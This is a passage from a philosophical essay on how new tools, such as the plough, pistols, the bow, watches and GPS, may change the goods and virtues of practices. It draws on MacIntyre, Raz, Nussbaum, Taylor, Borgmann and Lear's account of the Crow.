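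### The plough and gender roles

Historical examples like duelling involve one society and many changes at once, so it is hard to tell how much the tool contributed. A better method is to compare many societies that used different tools. The economists Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn did this for the plough in 2013, and their study is the strongest statistical evidence that a tool can have a lasting effect on social norms. Hopster and colleagues use it as one of their main cases.

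Where farmers use hoes and digging sticks instead of ploughs, men and women tend to share the work fairly evenly. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength and is harder to combine with looking after children. In societies that relied on the plough, men therefore did most of the farming and women did more of the work at home. The economists asked whether this division had affected ideas about gender long after most people stopped farming.

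The economists used the *Ethnographic Atlas* to compare how ethnic groups farmed before industrialisation with attitudes to gender and the position of women today. Cultures that traditionally used the plough now have less equal gender norms and fewer women in the labour force, in parliament and among the owners of firms. These differences remained after the economists allowed for income, religion, family structure, inheritance rules and the intensity of traditional agriculture, and also when they left out Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The effects are relatively small, as expected, because many other things influence gender roles.

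An obvious objection is that societies with unequal gender roles might have been more willing to adopt the plough in the first place. The economists tried to deal with this by using the suitability of land for ploughing as an instrumental variable. People's attitudes to women could not have made their land more suitable for the plough, so if groups on suitable land have less equal norms today, it is harder to argue that inequality came first. The method works only if suitable land affected gender roles solely by encouraging people to plough. Such land might also have encouraged a different pattern of settlement or property, for example, and statistical controls can remove only the differences that researchers have thought of and measured.

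Hopster and colleagues also point out that nobody knows for certain what gender roles were like in these societies before the plough. Some may have been relatively equal groups of hunter-gatherers, and others may have been herders whose norms were already quite unequal. The study therefore shows that societies with and without the plough came to differ, but not that any particular society changed its views on women when it started to plough.

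Hopster and colleagues use the idea of a niche to explain how a farming tool could affect who owns companies today. A niche is an environment people have modified in a way that helps some norms survive better than others. Where men produced most of the food, they gained economic power, which probably helped them gain political power too. Children imitated adults like themselves. In 2018 the same three economists also linked the plough to dowry, the custom in which a bride's parents pay the groom's family. Dowry makes daughters expensive, and parents in these societies invest less in them than in sons. That study supports the general explanation, but it is not an independent check on the earlier result because the same researchers did both.

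The economists measured social norms and women's participation in work and politics, but not the internal goods of farming, so their results don't show whether ploughing changed what farmers admired in one another's work. A farmer might have taken pride in a straight furrow or a well-trained ox, and someone with a digging stick could have had neither. The study is more informative about who had a chance to achieve such things. If men did nearly all the ploughing, women had little opportunity to become good at it or to help decide what good ploughing was.

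### Do tools determine what people value?

Technological determinism is the view that a society's technology determines its culture and norms. The motto of the 1933 World's Fair in Chicago was a cheerful version of it: "Science Finds – Industry Applies – Man Conforms". Anyone who claims that a tool changed a practice's values is likely to be called a determinist.

The same tool can have different effects, which is a problem for determinism. The bow may have made groups smaller in some parts of western North America and larger in others. The contraceptive pill gave many women more freedom, but Swierstra notes that in a patriarchal setting it could make refusing sex harder for a wife, because she could no longer point to the risk of pregnancy. He also describes a capsule of artificial blood that lets a bride pretend to be a virgin. The capsule helps her escape a norm, but it may also help the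 norm last, since nobody has to challenge it openly.

People's values also influence which tools exist. The American birth-control campaigner Margaret Sanger wanted women to be able to enjoy sex without risking pregnancy, and in the 1950s her organization and the philanthropist Katharine McCormick helped pay for the research that led to the pill. So at least some of the values people associate with the pill predate it. According to Swierstra, some people in the Netherlands had adopted a freer sexual morality long before the pill arrived, and others still live by the standards of the 1950s.

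Most philosophers who write about technomoral change reject determinism. Van de Poel and Kudina say that technology changes values indirectly, by creating situations that people have to interpret and can interpret in more than one way. *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* offers a "non-deterministic framework" that emphasizes individuals' experiences of ethical uncertainty. Hopster and colleagues regard technology as one of many causes, and think it may enable or trigger a change without being the main reason for it.

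This is sensible, but if technology only has to be one cause among many, almost any major social change will qualify. The share of Americans who thought that sex before marriage was "not wrong at all" rose from 29% in the early 1970s to 55% by the 2010s. The pill very probably contributed to this, but so did women's entry into paid work and a general rise in individualism, and the survey figures can't separate their effects. Hopster and colleagues also chose cases in which technology seemed important from the start, so their examples can show how a tool might change values but not how often it happens. The plough study is more convincing because it includes societies that did not use the plough.

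A group can have a real choice about how to use a tool even when its individual members have very little. British duellists kept sights and rifling out of most duels because enough of them agreed to. But a gentleman in the 1790s who preferred swords needed an opponent willing to fence with him, however good a fencer he was.

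## Do the goods change, or only the ways of achieving them?

On the realisation reading, a good fencer who had to duel with pistols lost one way of showing courage and could learn another. On the constitutive reading, duelling stopped offering one good and began offering a different one. The readings differ on what counts as a new good rather than a new form of an old one.

### The argument for new goods

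MacIntyre's account of practices supplies most of the case for the constitutive reading, which we can set out in steps:

1. Flourishing in a practice consists in achieving its internal goods through excellent activity.
2. What those goods are depends on the activity and its standards of excellence, which is why people can specify the goods only in those terms.
3. In some practices, tools partly make up both the activity and its standards.
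4. So when practitioners change their tools, they can change which internal goods there are to achieve.
5. So a change of tools can change what flourishing in the practice consists in.

Premise 1 is mostly a definition of "flourishing in a practice." A hedonist would reject it but would find the question about tools easy, since on that view a tool improves a life if it adds pleasure.

Premise 3 is easy to defend for many cases, though it may look like the controversial step. An archer tries to release the string cleanly, and we can't explain what that means without mentioning a bow. Plenty of tools are not like this. A novelist who changes from blue ink to black is still doing the same thing by the same standards. But Premise 3 is only the claim that some tools help make up a practice, and even someone who prefers the instrumental reading can accept that.

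The argument depends mainly on premise 2. MacIntyre observes that people can describe internal goods only in terms of the practice, but the argument needs the stronger claim that the goods would not exist without it. I may be able to describe a smell only as the smell of my grandmother's kitchen, but other kitchens could smell the same. Perhaps chess players likewise need chess to describe a kind of strategic imagination that some generals and merchants also have. Someone who thinks so can agree with MacIntyre about description and still say that a new tool only gives people new examples of an old good.

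### Raz on values that begin at a particular time

The philosopher Joseph Raz defended a version of the stronger claim in three lectures, *The Practice of Value* (2001). His "special social dependence thesis" is that some values exist only if social practices sustain them or once did. His general thesis is that nearly all other values depend on those values, at least for their point.

People sustain a value, in Raz's sense, when they behave roughly as they would if they were aware of it, and do so because they openly believe it is worthwhile to behave this way. They don't have to understand the value, and can be wrong about why their behaviour is worthwhile. On this definition, hunters who practised shooting only to get more meat could have sustained the excellence of archery before any of them thought of it as an excellence.

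Raz's main example is opera, which people created during an identifiable period. To know what an opera is, we need some idea of what a good one is like. For example, the words and the music should add to each other's meaning. So the people who created opera also created a new standard of success. Raz asks whether the excellence of Jewish humour could have existed before there were any Jews, and whether it makes sense to say that Haydn's string quartets revealed an excellence that everyone had overlooked.

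The same reasoning works for archery, since we can't understand what archery is without some idea of shooting well. Raz says almost nothing about technology, although he includes listening to CDs among the practices that sustain opera.

An opponent could reply that new practices give people access to values that already existed. Raz takes this possibility seriously, since he thinks mountains were beautiful before anyone had the concepts needed to appreciate them. He also argues that values are pointless without anyone to appreciate them, as with a novel nobody will ever read, but admits this doesn't prove that values depend on social practices. His case therefore rests mainly on how we think and talk about things like opera. That is real evidence, but an opponent could still insist that every possible excellence exists timelessly and that Haydn was merely the first to reach one of them. They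 would then have to accept that the excellences of games nobody will ever invent also exist, which is strange but not contradictory.

Raz exempts some values from the special thesis: pure pleasures of the senses, the beauty of nature, the value of people, and many values, such as freedom, whose point is to enable people to pursue other things. Neither the taste of caribou nor a hunter's freedom depended on a social practice. The thesis applies best to what Raz calls cultural values. Something can have a cultural value only if people know something about that value and pursue it. Cultural values include most of what MacIntyre calls internal goods.

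Raz's account supports only half of the constitutive reading, because he thinks new values can come into existence but doesn't think old ones end when people stop the practice. Greek tragedy needed a community of writers, performers and audiences to begin, but its forms of excellence have outlasted that community. If he is right, the excellence of throwing darts with a spear-thrower survived even where every hunter had taken up the bow, though young hunters no longer had a community in which they could easily learn to achieve it. Its survival may not have comforted hunters who had spent years learning the skill, but it does explain how hobbyists could take it up again.

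He also thinks that once a value exists, it "bears on everything, without restriction". A critic can use ideas learned from Greek tragedy to judge a modern film. A runner with a watch can ask whether a famous run from twenty years ago was evenly paced, even if no one could measure this at the time.

### Replies to Raz

Raz's lectures became a book, *The Practice of Value* (2003), with replies by the philosophers Christine Korsgaard, Robert Pippin and Bernard Williams.

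Pippin asks what counts as a sustaining practice under Raz's condition. *The Problem of Value Pluralism in Aesthetic Politics*, an essay on value in art and politics, quotes his example of two people who form a small cult and begin to treat all animals as having exactly the same moral status as persons. Raz can reply that a practice is necessary for some values but never sufficient, so the cult can't make its beliefs true by acting on them. But then the practice explains less than it seemed to, because we need another argument to show that what people are doing is worthwhile.

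The same problem arises for tools. When only one member of the running club had a watch, were personal bests already a good, or did they become one when her friends joined in? Raz says that new forms of the good take a definite shape only after many repeated actions and interactions. This suggests that there was no exact moment when personal bests became a good, which seems right but makes the thesis harder to test.

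In *The Dependence of Value on Humanity* (2003), Korsgaard examines Kant's idea that the fundamental characteristic of humanity is the power to set ends, and concludes that humanity is the ultimate source of value. If so, a bow, a watch or a club creates no value by itself. People create value when they adopt an end that the tool has made possible. The number of worthwhile ends could still grow as people invent things, but all of them would have value for the same underlying reason.

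Williams largely agreed with Pippin in his reply, which is about relativism, history and the existence of values. Raz, replying to all three, described the lectures as more or less a first stab at the subject.

*The Problem of Value Pluralism in Aesthetic Politics* adds its own objection, that the value may come before the practice. Painters who used Renaissance perspective may have been giving material form to beliefs people already held. This is the realisation reading applied to art. That reading is plausible for the contraceptive pill, since Margaret Sanger's values came before it, but much less plausible for archery, because nobody could have valued a clean release of the string before there were bows.

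### Nussbaum's constant spheres of experience

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum makes the best-known case for lasting goods in *Non-Relative Virtues* (1987). She argues that Aristotle began his account of each virtue with a sphere of experience, an area of life in which more or less everyone has to make choices, rather than simply listing the qualities that people admired in Athens. All people have to deal with the fear of death, for example, and with bodily appetites and limited resources.

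Each sphere gives us a "thin" definition of a virtue. Courage, for example, is a reliable disposition to act well in the face of serious harm, especially death. People can then argue for a "thick" definition of what acting well in that sphere involves. Nussbaum compares this to thunder. People had a word for the noise in the clouds before they knew its cause, so someone who credits Zeus and someone with a good scientific theory are explaining the same thing. Similarly, she treats Greek greatness of soul and Christian humility as rival accounts of one virtue, the right attitude to one's own worth.

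Nussbaum takes one example from Aristotle, who reports that the Greeks used to carry swords, a custom he considers rather barbaric. She says they once thought that courage meant waving swords around, and later developed a more inward and civic understanding of how to face death, which she regards as a better answer to an old question. We could say much the same about duelling. Swordsmen and pistol duellists both had to respond to the fear of death, and firing into the air was a new way to respond well.

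Nussbaum also thinks that members of traditional societies ask whether a new tool could contribute to a flourishing life, and adopt the parts of it that promise to solve problems they already have. This is probably true of many tools. But no one in the running club had a problem that the watch solved, and Nussbaum is making a general observation about cultural contact, without examining any particular tool in detail.

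One objection Nussbaum discusses is that a shared question may have no single answer. We can all hear thunder, but with courage we share only the danger, and nothing guarantees that there is one right response to it. She accepts that careful debate might leave several good answers, and that a general answer can take many local forms. Friends in England don't visit each other the way friends in ancient Athens did, but both can be real friends. She also points out that a judgment can depend on circumstances without being merely relative, as when a good navigator takes account of the weather and makes the correct decision.

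Nussbaum allows that new circumstances sometimes go further and change our view of what a virtue is. Someone who follows her can still reject the constitutive reading, because a change in our view of a virtue may mean only that we have learned more about a good that was always there.

Another objection is that no experience is free of culture. According to Michel Foucault, the ancient Greeks thought of sexual desire as similar to hunger and thirst, and paid little attention to whether someone desired men or women. Nussbaum agrees that culture shapes even our experience of our own bodies. But everyone has a body, starts life as a helpless baby and dies. She thinks this gives people from different societies enough in common to recognise each other's problems.

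Nussbaum's discussion of spheres that could disappear is the most relevant to tools. Aristotle thought that people need private possessions in order to be generous. Nussbaum accepts that a society without private property would also lack the virtues of managing property well. Karl Marx expected communism to make several other virtues unnecessary. Nussbaum is sceptical, partly because she thinks that removing one problem usually introduces another, and partly because she thinks that some conditions, such as mortality, are so central that without them we would no longer be living human lives.

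A tool could remove a smaller sphere, much as a change in property law could. If a new weapon made hunting completely safe, hunters would no longer need courage in the hunt, although they would still need it elsewhere. So Nussbaum can show that courage is a lasting human virtue, but not that any particular practice will always require it.

Her argument is also mostly about parts of life that nobody can avoid, such as having some attitude to death, whereas people can avoid most practices, including archery. Nussbaum does include play among the things every human life needs, and archery competitions could count as play, but we learn very little about what archers spend years trying to do from knowing that play is good. Raz and Nussbaum therefore disagree less than they might seem. Most of the virtues on her list belong to morality, and Raz thinks that many moral values do not begin with particular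 social practices. Someone could consistently believe that courage is a permanent virtue and that personal bests are a fairly recent good.

### Flourishing and human nature

Other philosophers look for lasting goods in facts about human beings as a species. In 1987, Nussbaum counted Philippa Foot among the writers who connected virtue with local norms. But in *Natural Goodness* (2001), Foot argued that we evaluate people in basically the same way as other living things. An oak with weak roots is defective, and so is a wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't join the hunt. People depend on cooperation, so they need to be able to trust each other's promises, and a person who breaks promises whenever it is convenient has a defect too.

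On Foot's view, tools can change what people promise each other, but they can't easily change the need to keep promises. One difficulty with this view is that using tools is part of how our species lives. Human beings had spears hundreds of thousands of years ago, so we can't work out what is good for a human being without tools and then add the tools. Foot could reply that human nature includes making and using tools in general, but not using any particular one.

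Thomas Hurka's *Perfectionism* (1993) gives a more abstract account, in which a good life develops the properties essential to human beings, including our physical powers and our capacities for theoretical and practical reasoning. Complex and challenging activities, such as chess, are especially valuable because they exercise these capacities more fully. On this account, a new tool gives people a new way to exercise old capacities, and we can compare activities by how much they demand of those capacities.

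This theory explains why learning to use a bow might be as worthwhile as learning to use a spear-thrower. It explains less well why someone would care about one of them in particular. If we told a keen fencer that another activity would exercise his body and mind exactly as much, he would probably think we had left out something he values in fencing. But he might just be attached to what he knows.

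MacIntyre later gave human nature a larger place in his ethics. In *After Virtue*, he had tried to defend Aristotle's ethics without what he called Aristotle's "metaphysical biology". In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), he wrote that he had been wrong to think ethics could be independent of biology. He compared human beings with dolphins and other intelligent animals, and emphasised how much people depend on others in childhood, illness and old age. He argued that we need virtues to learn to reason for ourselves and to give and receive care.

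But he didn't give up practices. He distinguished what makes someone good at a practice from what place the practice should have in a person's life or in a community. This distinction is probably the best way to combine the two sides. The watch can create a new form of excellence in running, while facts about human beings help determine how much of her life a runner should devote to it. If she neglects a sick friend to take another second off her time, she may be flourishing as a runner but not as a human being. The numbered argument is only about flourishing within a practice, so its conclusion is compatible with a fairly constant account of a good human life.

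### How general should a description be?

Whether a good seems to have survived a new tool depends partly on how generally we describe it. The statement that a hunter should respond well to fear and discomfort is true whether people hunt with spears or rifles. But it would not have helped an Inuit archer decide how long to lie in cold water while the caribou approached. An experienced hunter could have given much better advice, based on the range of the bow, the wind and the positions of the other archers, though much of it would have been out of date once people had rifles.

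Nussbaum deliberately keeps her thin definitions nearly empty so that people who disagree can use them to talk about the same virtue, and she relies on further debate to fill them in. Raz also thinks general values need more specific ones. He argues that people can pursue friendship only through the forms of friendship that exist, unless they are innovating. A statement like "Freedom is being allowed to act as one sees fit" is useful only to people who already know a good deal about freedom. Raz warns that relying on such abstract statements of value, and denying that we have to interpret them in context, leads to a dangerous kind of fanaticism.

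Raz illustrates the kind of knowledge required with two people. John knows the bus timetable perfectly and can tell you exactly which bus to take. Jane is a good judge of wine, and weighs so many things against each other when she chooses a bottle that she could never write down a complete procedure. Knowing the specific goods of a practice is like Jane's knowledge. This is one reason a close description of a good guides people well but is hard to produce, and has to change when the practice does.

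The trade-off is only partial, because a general description can still rule things out. In the ancient Greek city of Cyme, a man accused of murder was automatically convicted if the prosecutor could find enough witnesses among his own relatives. We can see that this law was unjust without a detailed theory of justice. Moderately specific descriptions can rule out more. Nussbaum mentions Aristotle's criteria for friendship, which include wishing each other well, enjoying each other's company and sharing a conception of the good. These criteria have lasted more than two thousand years and still exclude many relationships that people might call friendships, though they leave open details such as how often friends should visit each other.

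Some of the dispute about whether goods change is only about how generally we describe them. If one person says that runners have always valued testing themselves, and another says that personal bests are new, they may not disagree about anything. But there is a real disagreement about whether a general good, such as testing oneself, explains everything worthwhile in a specific one, such as a personal best.

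Raz argues that a good romantic comedy has a distinct form of excellence, even though the qualities that make it good, such as being entertaining, insightful and beautiful to watch, can also make a psychological thriller good. Its excellence lies in the special way it combines them. If he is right, a tool can produce a new good by combining qualities that already existed. Archery combines accuracy, strength, stillness and patience, all of which people had before anyone made a bow. Someone who favours the realisation reading can accept all of this but deny that the good is new.

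### When does a practice become a different one?

Premise 2 also creates a puzzle, because if standards of excellence help make a practice what it is, new standards might always make a new practice. The goods of a practice could then never change, and people who adopted a new tool would have left one practice for another.

MacIntyre avoids this result by saying that standards only partly define a practice. Raz describes how the early Victorian novel became the mid-Victorian novel as the standards for judging novels changed. We don't normally say that the novel ended and something else took over its name.

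He thinks this kind of change can happen in two ways without anyone noticing. People may come to like a variation on the usual standard until it becomes the usual standard. Or the practice may allow several equally good interpretations of what it values, and one of them becomes generally accepted. Before the watch, for example, members of the running club might have disagreed about whether a brave run was better than a steady one. If nothing they did or believed settled the matter, both sides could have been right. Steadiness then became the accepted standard because a watch could measure it. That standard came from an interpretation the practice already allowed, but the runners had not discovered that it was the right one all along.

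Raz's discussion of Truman Capote's *In Cold Blood* suggests a test for whether a practice has continued. The book is partly a novel and partly reporting, and we can judge it by the standards of both and ask whether its departures from them make it better. Similarly, a practice has arguably continued if people still judge new work in relation to the old standards, even when they decide that breaking one was worthwhile. If the old standards no longer help them judge anything, they have probably started a different practice.

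By this test, when hunters changed from the spear-thrower to the bow, archery replaced dart-throwing but hunting continued. An old dart-thrower's advice about how to swing the arm would have been useless to an archer, but advice about deer, weather and the behaviour of other hunters would have been as useful as ever.

Chess is a harder case. The queen was one of the weakest pieces until European players gave it its present powers in the late fifteenth century. The change made much of what experts knew about the opening useless, but players still aimed for checkmate and admired foresight. Most people think of this as a change within chess, although someone who defined the game by its exact rules would have to call it a new game.

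This question may often have no definite answer. Raz observes that things can belong to some kinds by degrees, as when one trip is more of a holiday than another. A practice can also become very different from how it started through many small steps, each of which clearly leaves it the same practice. In either case, newcomers have different excellences to achieve. But people in the practice still have a reason to care about continuity, because an older member's criticism carries more weight if everyone is still trying to do the same thing.

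### Is this relativism?

Even if goods depend on practices and practices depend on tools, it doesn't follow, according to Raz, that things are good only for people who happen to value them. Raz's thesis is about how some values begin, and doesn't limit where they apply afterwards. A radical relativist, by contrast, thinks that standards are valid only where people practise them, or subject to some similar social condition.

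He also denies that people can make something valuable by agreeing that it is. People's agreement helps make flowers suitable birthday presents, but it doesn't make lilies beautiful. A whole society can sustain a practice that is worthless or evil. Even if British gentlemen all agreed that an insult required a duel, we can still use everything we know about honour, death and the alternatives to argue that they were wrong.

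Different standards don't have to contradict each other. Raz points out that what makes a Byzantine church good might spoil a Gothic one. We judge each church as an example of its kind, and can then say without qualification that both are good buildings. Similarly, a good archer and a good spear-thrower can both be excellent hunters, although they do quite different things. Pippin adds that this tolerance has a limit, since Raz's principle allows "no value pluralism with respect to the value of pluralism".

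In a chapter called *Interlude*, Bernard Williams argued that a crude form of relativism is inconsistent. Its supporters claim that "right" can only mean "right for a particular society", and conclude that it is wrong to condemn or interfere with other societies. But they mean that this is wrong for everyone, which their own theory doesn't allow.

Williams did accept a more limited relativism, which he first proposed in 1974 and later called the relativism of distance. He distinguished real confrontations between ethical outlooks from notional ones. A confrontation is real if the other outlook is an option for us, meaning we could live by it in our circumstances without losing our grip on reality or deceiving ourselves on a large scale. The life of a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai is not an option for anyone today. Williams thought there is little point in calling such an outlook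 right or wrong, although he allowed that justice might be an exception. Critics have objected that we can understand people in the past without suspending our own ethical convictions.

Tools can help create this kind of distance. Nobody can live as a Bronze Age chief just by adopting his beliefs, because his way of life also depended on the weapons, farms and followers of his time. But hunters in Alaska who owned both bows and spear-throwers had a real choice between them. Williams was also writing about whole ethical outlooks, not the standards of a single craft. We can see that a 300,000-year-old spear is well made without asking whether we could live as its maker did.

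The constitutive reading therefore doesn't require even Williams's limited relativism. It fits better with three claims that Pippin, drawing on Hegel, has defended together. As Richardson (2014) describes them in *Robert Pippin's Visit to the Moral Innovation Seminar*, the claims are that what people ought to do depends on their historical community, that there are objectively right answers for people at a given time, and that we can compare views from different times as morally better or worse. The third claim is the hardest to apply to a change of tools, because an archer and a spear-thrower would each tend to judge the change by standards that favour their own skills.

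## When is the change a gain and when is it a loss?

People learn to judge weapons by using them, so neither an archer nor a spear-thrower can judge the arrival of the bow from outside every practice. But they may be able to do more than prefer what they already know. MacIntyre and the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor both think we can often compare two standards by looking at how people move from one to the other.

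### Learning from a failure

MacIntyre introduced this idea in *Epistemological Crises, Dramatic Narrative, and the Philosophy of Science* (1977), which starts with examples from everyday life. A man believes that his employers and colleagues value him highly, then suddenly loses his job. Another man's supposed close friends vote to keep him out of their club. Each has to work out what is true and how he could have been so wrong. MacIntyre calls this an epistemological crisis because they doubt their own judgment as well as a particular belief.

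Ending such a crisis takes more than a new belief. *Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions* (Lutz, 2019) explains that MacIntyre later listed three requirements. People have to solve the original problem, explain why their old way of thinking could fail in that way, and fit both the solution and the explanation into a larger story. If the man who lost his job simply decides that his boss is a liar, he still hasn't explained why he trusted him for ten years.

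The larger story may turn out to be wrong too. MacIntyre contrasts Jane Austen's Emma, who recognises her mistake and is immediately certain of her new account, with Hamlet, who learns that any account of events might fail. He thinks philosophers have usually been like Emma.

MacIntyre applies the same test to whole traditions of thought. Sometimes the members of a tradition can't solve a problem with their own ideas, but a rival tradition can solve it and explain why they were stuck. They then have a reason to prefer the rival even if they don't already share its standards. MacIntyre denies that anyone can reason from outside all traditions, so critics have asked whether this test is only a product of his own tradition. *In defense of the rationality of traditions* (2015) argues that this objection is mistaken. The objection matters less for tools, because hunters who disagree about a weapon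 usually have far more in common than Aristotelians and modern liberals do.

### Taylor on transitions

In *Explanation and Practical Reason* (1989), Taylor says that people who doubt that reason can settle deep disagreements often ask for "criteria", meaning considerations that both sides must accept and that are enough to show who is right. In a deep disagreement, there may be none. Taylor thinks we can often manage without them by showing that moving from one view to the other is a gain, and that nobody could tell an equally plausible story in which moving back is a gain. This shows only that the second view is better than the first, and a third view might be better than both.

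His main example comes from physics. Followers of Aristotle believed that nothing moves without a mover, so they looked in vain for something that kept pushing a cannonball after it left the cannon. Galileo and his successors held that continued motion needs no explanation, which solved the puzzle and showed why the search had failed. The Aristotelians had no similar account of where Galileo had gone wrong.

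In that example, both sides knew there was a problem. Taylor also considers a deeper disagreement, about what science is for. The older thinkers wanted to understand humanity's proper place in a meaningful universe, and could have dismissed Galilean science's power over nature as irrelevant. But everyone already recognises that knowing your way around and getting things done is one kind of understanding. On the older view, this kind of understanding should never have achieved much, so its spectacular success was very hard to explain. Taylor admits that neither side could have won a debate held before there were any results. The same must be true of many tools, which people can't fairly judge until somebody has used them for a while.

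Sometimes we can tell that a change is a gain from how it came about. Taylor imagines Joe, who isn't sure whether he loves Anne, because he resents her and vaguely assumes that nobody can resent someone they love. When he realises that people can feel both, he becomes sure that he loves her. He trusts his new view because he reached it by clearing up a confusion, and he doesn't need a separate standard to compare it with the old one.

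Taylor thinks moral change can work in similar ways. People who watched extremely cruel executions in eighteenth-century France thought pain mattered, but they also thought a terrible crime had upset the order of the universe and that a terrible punishment would help restore it. Once people stopped believing in such an order, they had a good reason to give the suffering more weight. Many of the changes that tools bring about also alter which value takes priority, and Taylor's account shows how such a change can be reasonable.

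### Judging the change from swords to pistols

Duelling is a useful case for this test because duellists complained that swords were less fair than pistols, since the better fencer was likely to win whoever had given the insult. Someone who took up pistols could also explain the problem with swords. A duel was supposed to show that a man would risk his life for his honour, but a sword fight also depended on how well he fenced. Like Joe, the pistol duellist would have separated two things that people had confused. A swordsman could accept this argument without first learning to admire pistols, so in this respect the change was a gain.

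However, a fencer could tell the opposite story, that pistol duellists found they had left life and death to luck, and that returning to swords would fix this by making a man's fate depend partly on the skill he had developed. I doubt this story is as good as the first, but it isn't silly, and a duellist who already cared about skill would find it convincing. We can therefore use the test to answer the question about fairness, but not to decide whether fairness matters more than skill.

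It also gives no answer about fencing as an activity. Duellists stopped needing fencing, but nobody had discovered that it was a confused or disappointing thing to do. MacIntyre and Taylor compare two attempts to do the same job, and the old way can offer goods that don't depend on how well the job gets done. The running club is an even clearer example, since the runners had no problem for the watch to solve.

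Taylor accepts limits of this kind. He defends the spread of equal respect for all human beings as a gain in understanding, but thinks it "almost certain" that people lose some goods of earlier, more enclosed ways of life. So a change can pass his test and still involve a real loss, which is a good reason not to treat the test as a complete account of whether people are better off.

### Borgmann's device paradigm

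The philosopher Albert Borgmann gave the best-known account of what people lose when a tool does its job well. In *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life* (1984), he contrasts central heating, which supplies only warmth, with the wood-burning stove it replaced. The stove also gave a family a place to gather and each person regular work, such as cutting wood, filling the firewood box or lighting the fire in the morning. This work took skill and some knowledge of the weather and the woods.

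Borgmann uses "device" for technologies such as central heating. A device supplies a commodity, which is what people want from it, through machinery that most users neither see nor understand. As the machinery improves, the commodity becomes easier, safer and quicker to get, and people need less skill and less contact with their surroundings and each other. Borgmann calls this pattern the device paradigm. In MacIntyre's terms, a device delivers an external good of a practice but removes the activity in which people achieved its internal goods.

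Borgmann wants people to protect some activities that demand effort and attention, which he calls focal practices, without giving up devices. His examples include running and preparing a proper family meal. Driving the same distance would not replace a run, because the runner's purpose isn't to get somewhere.

People are often glad to lose this engagement, which is a problem for Borgmann's account. Somebody had to get up in the cold to light the stove, and somebody, often the same woman every day, had to cook the family meal. Borgmann explains what such a person might miss but says less about whether she ever had a choice. The choice matters because chopping wood can be satisfying when you could turn on the heating instead.

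### GPS and Inuit wayfinding

*Satellite Culture* (Aporta and Higgs, 2005) applies Borgmann's ideas to Inuit hunters in Igloolik, in Nunavut, Canada. It describes how hunters found their way by the wind, the shapes of snowdrifts, the stars, the tides and the behaviour of animals, which took years of experience and quiet teaching to learn. In the mid-1990s, people began to worry that younger hunters relied too much on machines, including GPS receivers.

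A GPS receiver is close to a perfect example of a device. Someone asks where to go and gets an answer from satellites. *GPS gives directions, but what does it take away?*, an article in Popular Science, quotes the paper's description of this process, which "required no involvement of the traveler with the environment". The people in Igloolik who knew most about the old methods of navigation were mostly in their seventies and eighties. They had memorised hundreds of place names, and a hunter with a receiver could manage with far fewer.

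But the GPS receiver was only one of many changes. Those older people were also the last generation born on the land, so younger people were growing up differently whether or not they owned a receiver. Inuit hunters had already adopted rifles and snowmobiles, and a snowmobile driver has less time to study the snow. Aporta and Higgs themselves argue that we should study the pattern many devices create together instead of blaming one. That makes their view more plausible, but it also makes it harder to say how much knowledge would have survived without GPS.

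Their example also shows that a tool can replace one skill within a practice and leave most of the practice unchanged. A hunter with a receiver still has to judge whether the ice will hold and how to approach an animal. An experienced hunter caught in fog can check the receiver against signs in the wind and snow, and may learn something when the two don't match. Aporta has also used GPS to record the trails that Inuit travellers know. So a device need not separate people from the land, though this mostly applies to people who learned the older methods first.

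A loss is clearest when something goes wrong. In Igloolik and other communities in Nunavut, relatively young travellers who were lost or stuck have been unable to describe their location over the radio because they didn't know the place names, wind directions or trails that would have let more experienced people find them. GPS receivers can also break or freeze. Travellers can recognise this loss of knowledge as a failure even if they don't admire traditional wayfinding, because they want to get home.

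Taylor's test supports the older methods on this point. An elder can explain that the young traveller got into trouble because she had learned a position but not how that place was connected to anywhere else. The test also supports the receiver on other points. Someone without years of training can travel more safely with one than without it, and elders would presumably recognise getting lost as a failure. So learning both is probably best by this test, which is useful for a community that can still find teachers. The test doesn't show how much it would matter if everyone had reliable receivers and nobody could read snowdrifts.

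### When a way of life becomes impossible

In the cases so far, people could have kept using the old tool. Jonathan Lear's *Radical Hope* (2006) considers what happens when people can't continue their old way of life at all. Lear, a philosopher and psychoanalyst, writes about the Crow, a people of the northern Great Plains who moved onto a reservation in the 1880s. Conquest and the destruction of the buffalo herds forced this change on them, but a very large change in tools would also raise Lear's question of how anyone can judge or plan once their standards no longer apply.

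He starts from a remark by Plenty Coups, the last great chief of the Crow, who told his life story in old age to a white friend, Frank Linderman. Plenty Coups refused to talk about the years after the buffalo disappeared. He said the hearts of his people had fallen to the ground, and "After this nothing happened." Yet in those years he had farmed and had travelled to Washington to defend Crow land.

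Lear suggests that Plenty Coups may have meant something exact. A Crow warrior could plant a decorated coup-stick in the ground during a battle, after which he would not retreat from that spot. He could also "count coup" by striking an armed enemy with the stick before harming him. These were the highest forms of courage the Crow knew, and boys grew up preparing for them. They made sense only among peoples who fought each other over hunting grounds and recognised the same gestures. Once the United States government had stopped these wars, a man on the reservation could still push a stick into the ground, but this could not count as bravery, or even as failed bravery. Lear thinks that even cooking changed, from part of getting ready to hunt or fight to just a way of staying alive.

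On this interpretation, nothing happened because nothing could count as an event in a Crow life any longer. Lear says he doesn't know whether Plenty Coups meant this. Lear is describing a kind of loss possible for anyone whose idea of a good life depends on particular conditions, and we can accept this possibility even if Plenty Coups was only expressing grief.

MacIntyre and Taylor's tests are helpful here mainly because they show that Crow warriors had not found a problem in their idea of courage that reservation life then explained and solved. A stronger power made their way of life impossible. Surviving does not make a standard better, since the one it replaced may have been defeated without being wrong.

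### Hoping for a good without a description of it

Lear also asks what the Crow could reasonably aim at. They could no longer aim at the old good life, and they had no idea of a new one, because all their ideas about living well came from the life they were losing. He thinks Plenty Coups found an answer in a dream he had at about nine, long before the reservation. In the dream, buffalo came out of a hole in the ground, spread over the plains and disappeared, and then strange spotted animals came out of the same hole. A storm then knocked down every tree in a forest except one, the home of the chickadee, a small bird. The chickadee was physically weak but listened to others and learned from their successes and mistakes. The elders took the dream to mean that white people would take over the country, and that the Crow would keep their land only if they learned to listen in the same way.

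Lear thinks this helped in several steps. The dream let the Crow admit that their way of life would end, which would otherwise have been very hard for a people who expected only victory or death in battle. It then gave them a task, to pay attention and learn from others, that didn't depend on knowing the result. The Crow already admired the chickadee's kind of wisdom, so following its example was still faithful to Crow ideals. Finally, the dream supported the belief that something good would come of this, although nobody could say what.

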